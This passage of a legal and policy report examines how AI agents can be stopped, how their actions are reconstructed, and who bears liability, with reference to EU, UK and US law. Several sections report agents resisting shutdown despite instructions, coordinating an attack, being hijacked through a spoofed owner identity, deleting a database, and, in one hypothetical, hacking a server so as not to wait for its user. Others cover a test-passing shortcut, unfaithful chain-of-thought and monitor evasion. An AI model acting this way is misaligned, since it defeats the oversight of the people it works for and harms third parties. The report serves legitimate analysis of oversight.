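- the change alters the product's functions or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate;
- the type of hazard changes or the risk increases;
- someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

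Nannini and colleagues point out that this works for a separate update, but not for an agent that changes continuously while the same copy stays in use.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot satisfy the Act, because its provider cannot show that it still meets the requirements on accuracy, oversight and logging. Drift is hard to detect in a small sample. An agent with a constant 2% error rate will make four or more errors in 100 decisions about one time in seven, so four errors do not prove that it has changed. Forty errors in 1,000 decisions would be strong evidence that it has. They recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, comparing its results with the original assessment, and defining thresholds that trigger a review.

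Much depends on what "untraceable" means. A provider can avoid some drift by clearing the memory after each application, but this makes the agent less useful. For teams of agents, Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has published adequate methods for showing that drift stays within limits. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a more encouraging study, in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. But a monitor that checks each step for signs of a task going wrong may miss drift in a credit agent whose individual refusals all look reasonable.

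Nannini and colleagues described their conclusion as the current legal position in April 2026, before the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU law already regulates. Credit assessment is in the first group, according to National Law Review. Article 111 generally exempts high-risk systems placed on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. A significant design change could therefore make an older agent subject to these duties for the first time.

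### Keeping evidence and erasing data

Saved versions of an agent's memory help a provider trace drift and help a court find out why the agent refused a customer. But the memory often contains personal data, which the GDPR forbids companies from keeping longer than its purpose requires. The GDPR also gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions.

In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, companies must separate memory by user and by purpose, set strict retention periods and design the memory so that they can erase a person's data.

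These duties can conflict with the need for evidence. For example, the instalment agent might refuse a customer because of a note that she paid late in May. She says the note is wrong and asks the furniture maker to erase it. If the company deletes every copy, neither side can later prove why the agent refused her. The GDPR therefore exempts data from erasure when it is necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, and the customer can sometimes ask the company to keep the data but restrict its use. The exemption is unlikely to justify keeping everybody's notes indefinitely in case a dispute arises.

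A sensible solution is to delete the note from the agent's memory and, while a claim remains realistic, keep a restricted copy that the agent cannot access. Retaining ordinary logs involves a similar trade-off. Compaction complicates deletion because a summary may combine facts about several customers and still contain the information after the original note is deleted. Nannini and colleagues observe that data protection and conformity assessment lead to the same design, a memory with clear limits that people can inspect and erase.

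### Where somebody can stop an agent

A message such as Yue's "STOP OPENCLAW" gives the model more text to process but does not itself switch anything off. Perez points out that revoking a credential or cutting a connection works regardless of what the model outputs.

Experimental evidence weighs against relying on instructions to stop an agent. Perez cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules. The tests were artificial, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, models resisted about 16% of the time.

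Agents can also be too easy to stop. In a case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A good stop control has to check who is using it and work without the agent's cooperation.

Perez identifies six places where someone can intervene, usually under the control of different companies:

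| Place | Who typically controls it | What an intervention there can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools | Deployer | Attempts through another tool or route |
| The server running the orchestration software | Deployer or cloud company | A copy that someone starts elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model developer | The orchestration software and calls already sent |
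| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover acquisition and not operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems; a power cut can also corrupt the logs |

Intervening at any of these places does not reverse what the agent has already done. If the model developer cuts off the purchasing agent after it orders the foam, the supplier will still ship it. The sub-agent, which runs on another company's servers, may also continue with its last instructions.

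Copies can also coordinate. During the Hugging Face intrusion, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared software repository, and 700 of them joined the attack. Perez counts that channel as another place to intervene.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Perez objects that the Act does not define a safe state or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. Public authorities can order a system off the market but cannot use the stop button themselves. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed, seven contained a binding stop requirement, and only those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam provided for halting an AI system in operation.

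Perez also studied 1,213 reported AI incidents and found that in about 80% of them nothing stopped the system. In some incidents, a stop would have been possible, but nobody had provided for it. In those cases, agents and physical systems mostly had no technical means of being stopped, while with deepfakes and fraud someone usually had the means but no clear authority to use them.

Two language models classified the incidents. They agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible, so the findings about what was missing are less reliable. Incidents that someone stopped early may also never be reported.

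### What an injunction can reach

If the deployer will not stop its agent, someone the agent is harming can ask a court for an injunction, as Amazon did against Perplexity. Suppose the purchasing agent and its sub-agent send a fabric wholesaler's website so many price requests that other customers cannot use it. To get a preliminary injunction from a US federal court, the wholesaler would normally have to show four things:

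- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardship favours it;
- the order is in the public interest.

In *Winter v Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a possibility of irreparable harm is not enough to justify a preliminary injunction. English courts deciding whether to grant an interim injunction ask whether there is a serious issue to try, whether money would be an adequate remedy, and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision.

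The wholesaler also needs a legal right to enforce. In *eBay v Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction for trespass to chattels against a company whose program kept searching eBay's site. In *Intel v Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the same tort to emails that did not damage Intel's computers or impair their functioning. The wholesaler should therefore collect evidence that its site slowed down.

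An injunction has to be directed at people or companies. In US federal courts, it binds the parties, their officers and employees, and others who have notice of it and act in concert with them. The furniture maker would have to comply, but the sub-agent's supplier might not have to if it knew nothing of the dispute.

Careless wording in court orders creates further gaps. After a court blocked the US government's ban on deepwater drilling in 2010, the government withdrew the ban and issued a second one with the same effect. An appeals court held that the injunction covered only the first. In a dispute between Epic Games and Apple, the Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether a company can be held in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that does not mention the company's conduct.

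An order to "stop the agent" would leave similar doubts about copies, sub-agents and queued requests. The wholesaler should ask for specific steps: close the agent's accounts on its site, cancel queued requests, notify the sub-agent's supplier, start no replacement copy, and confirm under oath that the requests have stopped. The Federal Trade Commission required sworn confirmation when it ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete models it had built from users' faces without proper consent. Perez points out that an outsider cannot easily verify this kind of deletion, because anyone with access can copy a model quickly.

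If nobody knows who runs the agent, an English court can make an order against unidentified defendants, as one did in *AMP v Persons Unknown* (2011) to stop the spread of intimate images from a missing phone. Someone must still be able to carry out the order, so it may be more useful to direct it at a hosting company or model developer. Courts have already used intermediaries in this way. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove links from searches for a person's name even if the original article stays online.

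Even an urgent injunction takes hours or days to obtain, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Injunctions are therefore more useful when an agent keeps causing harm than when the harm is already done.

### When the deployer's authority ends

The furniture maker can withdraw its agent's authority without going to court, but outsiders may not know it has. A company that dismisses a human purchasing agent can remain bound to suppliers who reasonably believe that the agent still has authority. Courts would probably reason similarly about software that keeps ordering from the usual account. The maker should therefore revoke the agent's credentials, unless they expire automatically, and tell its suppliers that the agent's authority has ended.

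A principal's death is more difficult, because the person who died may have been the only one who knew about the agent. A company survives its owner, but a sole trader or private individual could leave behind an agent that keeps buying. In English law, a human agent's authority traditionally ends when the principal dies, even if nobody knows yet. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, it ends only when the agent has notice of the death. Neither rule was written for software, so it is unclear whether an email about the funeral counts as notice if it reaches the agent's inbox before the agent places another order.

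The bank is the more practical place to intervene. Under the UK's Bills of Exchange Act 1882, a bank's authority to pay a customer's cheques ends when it has notice of the customer's death. Other rules and the account terms govern an agent's electronic payments, but executors who tell the bank of the death at once give it a reason to block those payments.

When a court winds up an English company, payments the company made after the petition was filed are void unless the court approves them. If the agent paid for the foam during that period, the supplier might have to return the money, even though it had received an ordinary order from the usual account. A liquidator therefore needs a list of the company's agents and their credentials as urgently as a list of its bank accounts. The agent builder can also become insolvent, and its customers may then lose the only people who know how to shut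 the agent down safely.

### Stopping without causing further harm

Perez compares stopping an agent with shutting down a chemical plant, where operators must follow a set order because an abrupt halt can cause an explosion or a toxic release. A shutdown went wrong in Quebec in 2013, when firefighters put out a fire on a parked locomotive and shut it down, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running, the air brakes lost pressure, and the handbrakes were too weak to hold the train. It rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people.

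A purchasing agent is less dangerous, but it can still leave work half finished. It may have cancelled the old foam contract without placing a new order, or paid for goods without giving a delivery address. A reasonable order for stopping it would be:

1. Freeze the payment credential.
2. Block new tasks and ask the sub-agent's supplier to do the same.
3. Save the memory, the logs and a list of unfinished actions.
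4. Have an employee complete or cancel each unfinished order.
5. Shut down the software and watch the accounts for further activity.

If the agent is deleting data, the deployer should cut all its access immediately, even at the cost of some records.

Stopping a model affects everyone who uses it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. A business whose agent relied on Fable 5 would have lost the model through no fault of its own, and any claim against the agent's builder would have depended on the contract between them.

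Court procedure offers some protection to a defendant wrongly ordered to stop an agent. An applicant for an interim injunction in England usually has to promise to compensate the defendant if the court later finds it should not have granted the order. US federal courts normally require the applicant to provide security. A deployer whose supplier shuts down its agent out of caution has no such protection unless its contract provides it.

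Someone must also decide when the agent may run again. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and let each aircraft return to service only after specified corrections. Perez found no AI law that settles who may restart a system or on what evidence, so the furniture maker has to decide this for itself. The decision matters because a restarted agent will load its saved memory, and it may order the same foam again unless someone has restored the instruction about certified foam.

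## Reviewability: reconstructing and checking what an agent did

The furniture maker needs to know how the foam order came about before it lets its agent run again, and the burned customer's lawyer will want to know too. The agent's own summary might contain only the fact that the workshop is fully stocked, so both depend on records that somebody chose to keep before anything went wrong.

### Reviewing the whole process

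English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies, offers a model for such an inquiry. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, explain that courts generally examine how a decision was made rather than whether it was right. They check, for example, whether the official considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant and did not hand the whole decision to someone else. Officials have no general duty to give reasons, so a court can find a decision unlawful without knowing what the official was thinking.

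Cobbe and colleagues would examine automated decisions in a similar way, in companies as well as in government. They divide the process into four stages:

- commissioning: defining the problem, assessing the impact and buying the system;
- model building: collecting data, training and testing;
- decision-making: deployment, use and consequences;
- investigation: audit and disclosure.

For the purchasing agent, the most useful document may be a director's email, sent months before the order, agreeing to let the agent pay without approval. Or it may be the agent builder's test plan, if the plan has no test for lost instructions.

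The framework dates from 2021 and concerns decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. It fits agents less well, because a loan decision has one set of inputs, whereas the foam order came after thousands of steps. The agent could also bring in a sub-agent that nobody had assessed when the maker bought the system, so a reviewer has to look for new commissioning decisions made during the run.

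Cobbe and colleagues recommend keeping records that are accurate, proportionate, and relevant and comprehensible to the people who will ask for an account, rather than recording everything. Incomplete records can mislead people about where the fault lies. If the furniture maker has only the sub-agent's order to the supplier, it will look as if the sub-agent ignored the requirement for a certificate. The purchasing agent's message to the sub-agent might show that the sub-agent never received that requirement.

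### What happened, why, whether it was allowed, and who could have stopped it

These four questions need different records, and different people usually hold them.

| Question | In the foam case | Records that help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Which foam did the agent order, when, and from which account? | Tool calls and their results, the supplier's order record, the bank's payment record |
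| Why did it happen? | Did the instruction about certified foam reach the model before it placed the order? | The text the model received, the model version, retrieved notes, messages to the sub-agent |
| Was it permitted? | Did the order break the maker's instructions, a contract or the law? | Dated instructions, purchasing policy, credential settings, contracts |
| Who could have prevented it? | Who knew that instructions could disappear, and who could have added a check? | Test reports, complaints from other customers, manuals, internal emails, staff rotas |

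A claim may not need all four answers. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the tribunal knew what the chatbot had told the customer and what the airline's policy was, and it decided the case without finding out why the chatbot was wrong. A negligence claim depends much more on who could have prevented the loss, and the agent's log contains little about that. Even a perfect record of all 10,800 actions would not show whether the builder had seen the same failure at another customer's business.

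### Missing records and runs that nobody can repeat

Cobbe and colleagues use "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people who design or run a system do not think to keep information that a reviewer will later need. For example, the builder might log every payment but not the text that the model received beforehand, because it never expected a dispute about a lost instruction.

Other records exist but belong to someone else. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a supervisor may see only the final output when the decisive event occurred in a tool call or a delegated task, and another company may control the log. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not obtain information on how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because intellectual property rights protected the third-party system. A deployer has the best chance of securing access to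 a supplier's logs before signing the contract.

With conventional software, an investigator can often fill a gap in the record by running the program again with the same input. This is unreliable with agents because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks among them partly at random, so the same input can lead to a different action. Reed and colleagues call a model's precise response "unpredictable and irreproducible". Circumstances may also have changed since the original run. For example, the foam supplier may have changed its prices, or the model developer may have withdrawn the version that placed the order.

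If the agent buys certified foam in a rerun, that does not prove it had the instruction the first time. Repeated runs can still show how often a given input leads to a given mistake, but only if somebody kept the input. Otherwise, experts would have to make up part of the situation they were testing.

### The model's account of itself

When an investigator asks an agent why it acted as it did, the language model generates text that fits the material in its context window, as it does for any other question. It has no stored memory of the calculation that led to the action. This applies to the written "confession" to deleting the database that the founder of PocketOS put in the title of his article. If the context window contains the log, the agent's answer may summarise it accurately, but the log itself is better evidence.

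Many models also write out reasoning before they act, known as a chain of thought. This is more useful than an explanation requested afterwards, because the model writes it before acting and uses it as input for what follows. But it can still leave out what influenced the result. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. In their reasoning, they justified the answer on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern.

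Such an explanation can still help a court by suggesting what to investigate. Suppose the purchasing agent wrote that it chose the foam because no certificate was required. Experts could restore the missing instruction to the saved input, run the step many times and count how often the agent still buys uncertified foam. If it never does, the explanation has some support beyond the model's own account.

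Researchers have other ways to explain a model, such as measuring how its output changes when they alter parts of the input. For a single credit decision, this might show that a note about late payment counted heavily against the applicant. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that these techniques, developed mainly for static models, work less well for systems whose decisions build on one another. The step that made the foam order go wrong might have come 4,000 actions earlier, when the agent saved a badly worded note. An explanation of the final step would show only that the agent relied on the note.

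### Ninety hours of checking

Even a complete and accurate record can be too long to use. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each action, reviewing the 10,800 actions in the agent's three-week run takes 90 hours, or more than two full working weeks.

A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each agent message has little time to judge it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five agents, which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words to answer the question. The average message was therefore about 80 words long, which takes 20 seconds to read at 240 words a minute and leaves the reviewer ten seconds to decide whether the message makes sense.

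Checking the actions as they happen would still take three quarters of an employee's 40-hour week. Because the agent runs day and night, about 76% of its actions would fall outside that employee's working hours.

Checking a random sample takes less time but is likely to find only common problems. The furniture maker could check 540 actions, or 5% of the total, in four and a half hours. If 108 of the 10,800 actions were faulty, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them, but if the foam order were the only faulty action, the chance of finding it would be 5%. Starting with the actions that could do the most damage would be better. A list of payments above 5,000 euros would probably contain the foam order near the top, though it would miss a cheap order for a dangerous product.

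### What people can realistically oversee

Passi and Singh studied this kind of checking for Data & Society, a research institute. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks. The scientists set repeatable tasks, run the agents, and examine the results, records and failures. In July 2026 Passi and Singh published findings on three forms of oversight: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering the agent by setting its instructions and limits before it starts.

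Their best example of auditing involves fruit flies. The scientists asked an agent to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed the test. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had produced the answer.

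For monitoring, a researcher showed Passi and Singh a graph of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, so the researcher can spot some errors at a glance before the analysis continues. But if one programming language counts from zero and another from one, an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible. Passi and Singh conclude that builders should show users the few signs that reveal a serious problem rather than a running log of everything. They consider live monitoring harder than auditing because users have to interpret the same mass of information while the agent is still acting.

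The scientists debated how much of the method to put in their instructions when steering the agent. With short instructions, the agent had to make more assumptions and did slightly worse in one small trial. Detailed instructions cost more to run, and one scientist worried that they would give away the solution. A company that has to specify every step also loses much of the benefit of using an agent.

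Passi and Singh argue that users can oversee a system only if they know enough about it, can observe what it does, can control it and can intervene in time. In the systems they observed, builders concentrated on intervention, with pause buttons and confirmation prompts, and neglected knowledge and observation. Users may then become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others helped cause. Reliable agents can make this worse, because a person who has approved hundreds of correct actions tends to stop checking carefully.

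The evidence comes mainly from one laboratory and is strongest on auditing. Passi and Singh did not count how often oversight failed. The laboratory did not watch its agents continuously, so the leg graph shows what a useful warning sign looks like but does not measure how well people supervise a running agent. The purchasing manager has less time and technical knowledge than these scientists, though her task is simpler in one respect, because the foam either has a fire certificate or does not.

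A court would need to consider what the furniture maker gave the manager to work with. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers give whoever oversees an agent the time, training and authority to do so, and decide beforehand who may stop the agent, revoke its credentials or demand the supplier's records. A company that gave one manager an hour a week to oversee 10,800 actions would struggle to show that its supervision was reasonable.

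### Logs and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties on records and supervision apply only to high-risk systems, so from December 2027 they would cover the furniture maker's credit agent but not its purchasing agent.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer's logs. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods. The provider must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

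These rules leave two gaps for claimants. First, except for certain biometric systems, the Act does not list which events a log must record. A credit agent's log might show that the agent refused an applicant at 10.14 but omit the note about late payment that the agent had read beforehand. Second, the six-month period for keeping logs is short compared with the time people have to sue. Under the EU's product liability rules, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible company, and the provider may have lawfully deleted the log before then.

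Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), override or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the people the deployer assigns to oversight need competence, training, authority and support. The same article requires the deployer to suspend a system when it has reason to think the system may present a risk, a duty that Reed and colleagues treat as absolute.

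A Tech Policy Press article objects that human oversight under Article 14 depends on people being able to understand an agent's behaviour and halt or reverse its actions. Someone can reverse a credit refusal by reconsidering the application, but money an agent has paid to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. It also criticises the Act for relying mainly on human attention for oversight rather than on technical tools such as automatic logging. That criticism is only partly fair, because Article 12 requires automatic logging. The stronger point is that Article 14 gives providers no guidance on how one person can follow thousands of actions.

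Reed and colleagues fear that compliance will become box-ticking. An inspector can confirm that a log exists and that the company appointed a supervisor without learning whether the supervisor ever opened the log. It would be better for the inspector to pick one refusal and ask the company to reconstruct it from its records.

The rejected applicant also has rights. Article 86 of the Act entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions that significantly affect them. The GDPR gives similar rights over automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, in a form the person can understand. A complex formula is not enough, and presumably neither is a fluent explanation from the model that does not match the procedure the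 company applied.

### Getting evidence before a court

The burned customer has a damaged chair, a receipt and medical records, but the furniture maker and its suppliers hold all the information about the agent.

In England, the parties to a civil case generally have to disclose relevant documents under their control, including ones that harm their case, and a court can also order outsiders to produce documents. US federal courts can impose measures on a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information once it should have expected a lawsuit. They can tell a jury to presume that lost information was unfavourable, but only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A builder that deleted a log on schedule before anyone complained would probably not meet that condition. The EU's new product liability directive lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the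 court to order disclosure, and a company that refuses may face a presumption that its product was defective.

British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, many of them on evidence of shortfalls from an accounting system called Horizon. English law has traditionally presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the branch managers, who could not examine Horizon, had no access to such evidence. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. Some of the most important evidence came from a log of known errors kept by Fujitsu, the supplier, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing. The furniture maker might likewise find the best evidence about its agent in the builder's list of faults.

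A party that obtains a record still has to persuade the court to rely on it. In the United States, judges have considered a new Federal Rule of Evidence 707 to address this. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains in its May report that the rule would fill a gap in Rule 702, which requires expert witnesses to use sufficient facts and reliable methods. Rule 702 may not apply when someone who merely pressed a button presents an AI system's output, and nobody can cross-examine the software.

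The draft that the judiciary published for comment in August 2025 applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Most commentators found "machine-generated" too broad, but they disagreed about whether the problem was urgent and whether the law should always require an expert. The committee's redraft covers only artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The other side would also have to receive reasonable notice.

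Rule 707 would hardly affect an ordinary log, because it covers only output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, and an entry recording a payment at 14.02 is not an opinion. But a furniture maker facing 90 hours of reading might give the whole log to another AI system, which concludes that the builder's software lost the instruction. If the maker offered that conclusion in court without an expert, the rule would apply.

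Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee decided to study the draft further rather than recommend action. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the United States needs the rule at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* from LCJ, an advocacy group for companies and defence lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Until they decide, judges have to apply the existing rules on experts and on proof that a document is genuine.

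The symposium also considered a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, convincing fakes made with AI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta warned of the danger to US courts, although there have been few cases so far. A dispute about an agent could involve a forged screenshot of an instruction the purchasing manager never gave. The bank's and supplier's records offer some protection, since a forger at the furniture maker cannot easily change them.

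### Supervision after the event

Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators can still manage risk by reviewing failures afterwards. Such reviews are meant to establish why something failed, so that the firm can prevent a repetition, and to find patterns that other firms should guard against. With agents, the reasons are hard to recover, and one breach is weak evidence of whether the same agent, or a similar one, will do the same thing again. Reed and colleagues want supervisors to have live access to logs and test results, clear procedures for raising an alarm and possibly the power to suspend a system. They expect supervisory AI systems to do most of this supervision, because people cannot do it fast enough. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, recommended that the regulator develop such a system.

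The argument is persuasive where harm is fast and permanent. An inquiry could not have saved PocketOS's bookings, and neither could a human supervisor with nine seconds to react. Only software that automatically blocked the deletion, or held it until a person approved it, would have helped.

Automated supervision creates extra work. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, the purchasing agent will cause about 108 false alarms in three weeks, or about five a day. A company with fifty such agents would have more than 250 a day. Reed and colleagues also acknowledge that training may reward agents for finding ways around monitors. Somebody therefore has to review the monitor's decisions afterwards and look for harmful actions it missed.

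Review after the event also has uses that live supervision does not. A court can order compensation for what an agent did without predicting what it will do next. The Mills Review, as quoted by Reed and colleagues, says that knowing what an agent did, on what authority and with what result can resolve individual complaints, and that the same information across many cases can reveal wider patterns. Even if one breach is a poor guide to the next, a regulator would learn a good deal from a hundred complaints about missing certificates.

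People can also correct an agent's mistake without a full explanation of why it happened. For example, Railway's 48-hour period for reversing deletions protects customers from an agent's mistaken deletions, whatever caused them.

The Dutch benefits scandal involved a scoring model rather than an agent, but it shows why later review matters: families needed an investigation of past decisions to be compensated at all, although it came years too late to prevent the harm. Reed and colleagues recount that the tax authority's automated system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud, and that the authority's recovery of their debts did lasting damage. The data protection regulator rejected the authority's argument that no human had decided to discriminate. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, the government resigned the following month,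 and the state has since paid compensation to affected parents.

Reviews of any kind can discourage firms from keeping good records. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm with minimal monitoring can plausibly plead ignorance, while rigorous monitoring produces evidence against the firm and obliges it to act. If a bank checks for bias to satisfy its financial regulator, the evidence it finds may also reveal breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act. Courts can reduce the advantage of weak monitoring by drawing conclusions from missing records, and regulators can reward openness. The UK's Information Commissioner, for example, promises in its enforcement policy to consider self-reporting and strong accountability arrangements when deciding how to respond to a breach.

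## Who should bear the loss: the competing liability rules

Even a complete record of what the agent did does not determine who should pay. The foam order caused two losses, and the competing rules treat them differently. The customer suffered a physical injury, a burn. The furniture maker suffered pure economic loss, meaning it lost money without injury or damage to its property. It paid 48,000 euros for foam it cannot use, so its loss is that sum minus whatever it recovers by reselling the foam.

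IMDA's working group in Singapore agreed on four considerations for any liability rule: holding people to account, compensating victims, deterring harmful conduct and leaving room for innovation. These aims conflict. If only careless companies have to pay, some victims will get nothing, but compensating every victim will sometimes mean making a company pay when it did nothing wrong.

### Liability for fault

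Under a fault-based rule, people and companies pay only for harm their own carelessness caused. The rule rewards care, because a builder that tests its agent properly is less likely to have to pay. Courts can also apply it without waiting for new legislation.

IMDA's group tested the rule on an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y. With every task, she tells it to ask her before taking any sensitive or high-impact step. One evening she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her details are in a document stored with a cloud company, whose service is down for maintenance. The agent writes in its reasoning that it would normally consult Alice, but she is asleep and the class may fill up. It then hacks the cloud company's servers to get the document. The intrusion prolongs the outage and exposes other people's files, and some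 of those people lose money to identity thieves.

No party in this scenario was clearly careless. The browser tool followed the model's instructions. Alice gave a sensible instruction, and the group doubted that an ordinary user should have to watch a general-purpose agent constantly. The cloud company had industry-standard security. Company Y and the model developer could have tested the agent more, but the group could not easily say how much testing would have been enough. Even if a court found a breach, it might decide that the victims were too distant from Company Y to be owed a duty of care, or that hacking was too remote a consequence of booking a class. The group accepted that the harm could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care.

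Members disagreed about how serious the problem of proof is. Some thought courts could manage it as they do in other complicated cases. Others thought a claimant would find it almost impossible to show, for example, that a developer had used too little training data. The group suggested simpler dispute procedures, duties to keep records, and presumptions in the claimant's favour. A cheap procedure matters most for small losses, because few people would hire an expert witness to recover the price of a mistaken purchase. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from an American advocacy group, cites a reported example in which OpenAI's agent Operator spent a user's money without authorisation.

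The European Commission proposed presumptions of this kind in 2022. Its AI Liability Directive would have kept fault as the basis of liability, but given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each member state still sets its own rules for fault-based claims. The presumptions would not have helped Alice's victims much if nobody had been careless.

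The burned customer has an easier case than they do. The furniture maker put foam into chairs without looking for a fire certificate, which was careless whoever ordered the foam. If she bought the chair directly from the maker in England, she does not need to prove carelessness, because a business that sells goods to a consumer is responsible for their quality no matter how careful it was.

The maker will find it harder to recover its 48,000 euros. English negligence law generally does not compensate pure economic loss unless the defendant took on responsibility for protecting the claimant from it. Singapore's courts apply the same test for a duty of care to every kind of loss, which may help the maker slightly. Its main claim against the agent builder is in contract, but the contract probably limits the builder's liability. Statutes in both countries let courts refuse to enforce some unreasonable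 limits. Even so, IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility until the user carried all the risk.

The furniture maker could have avoided the loss if its contract with the foam supplier had let it cancel the order. In one of the group's examples, a company whose staff review its agent's purchases once a week keeps a right to cancel them within that week. But a supplier that has already cut foam to order has little reason to grant such a right.

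### The agent as an employee

An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if it took care in choosing and supervising the employee. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that a company cannot be vicariously liable for its AI, because AI is not a legal person. As Mishcon de Reya explain, vicarious liability requires another legal person whose liability the company answers for.

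Some scholars would remove this obstacle by making the deployer pay whenever its agent does something that would have been a legal wrong if an employee had done it. They argue that a business that profits from delegating work should bear the ordinary risks of that work, and should not be able to reduce its liability by replacing staff with software. If a human buyer had forgotten the instruction about certified foam, the furniture maker would have been liable for the mistake. Under this rule, a claimant would only need to compare the agent's conduct with a competent employee's, without showing how the software failed.

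The comparison with employees does not always work. Few human assistants would hack a server to book a class, and a standard designed for people may be too low for software that can read a thousand supplier documents in a minute. Who would count as the employer is also unclear. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who injured someone. The House of Lords held the authority liable, not the firm that had hired the crane, because the authority still controlled how the driver worked. On that reasoning, the agent builder looks more like the employer than the furniture maker does, because the furniture maker only told the agent what to buy. The Court of Appeal later accepted that two companies could both be vicariously liable for one worker, which might suit agents better.

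English law already reaches a similar result where a defendant owes a "non-delegable" duty, which it cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. *New tech old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) recounts the Taskforce's example of a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, although it can ask the developer to contribute to the damages. According to Mishcon de Reya, this applies even if the trust used the AI carefully.

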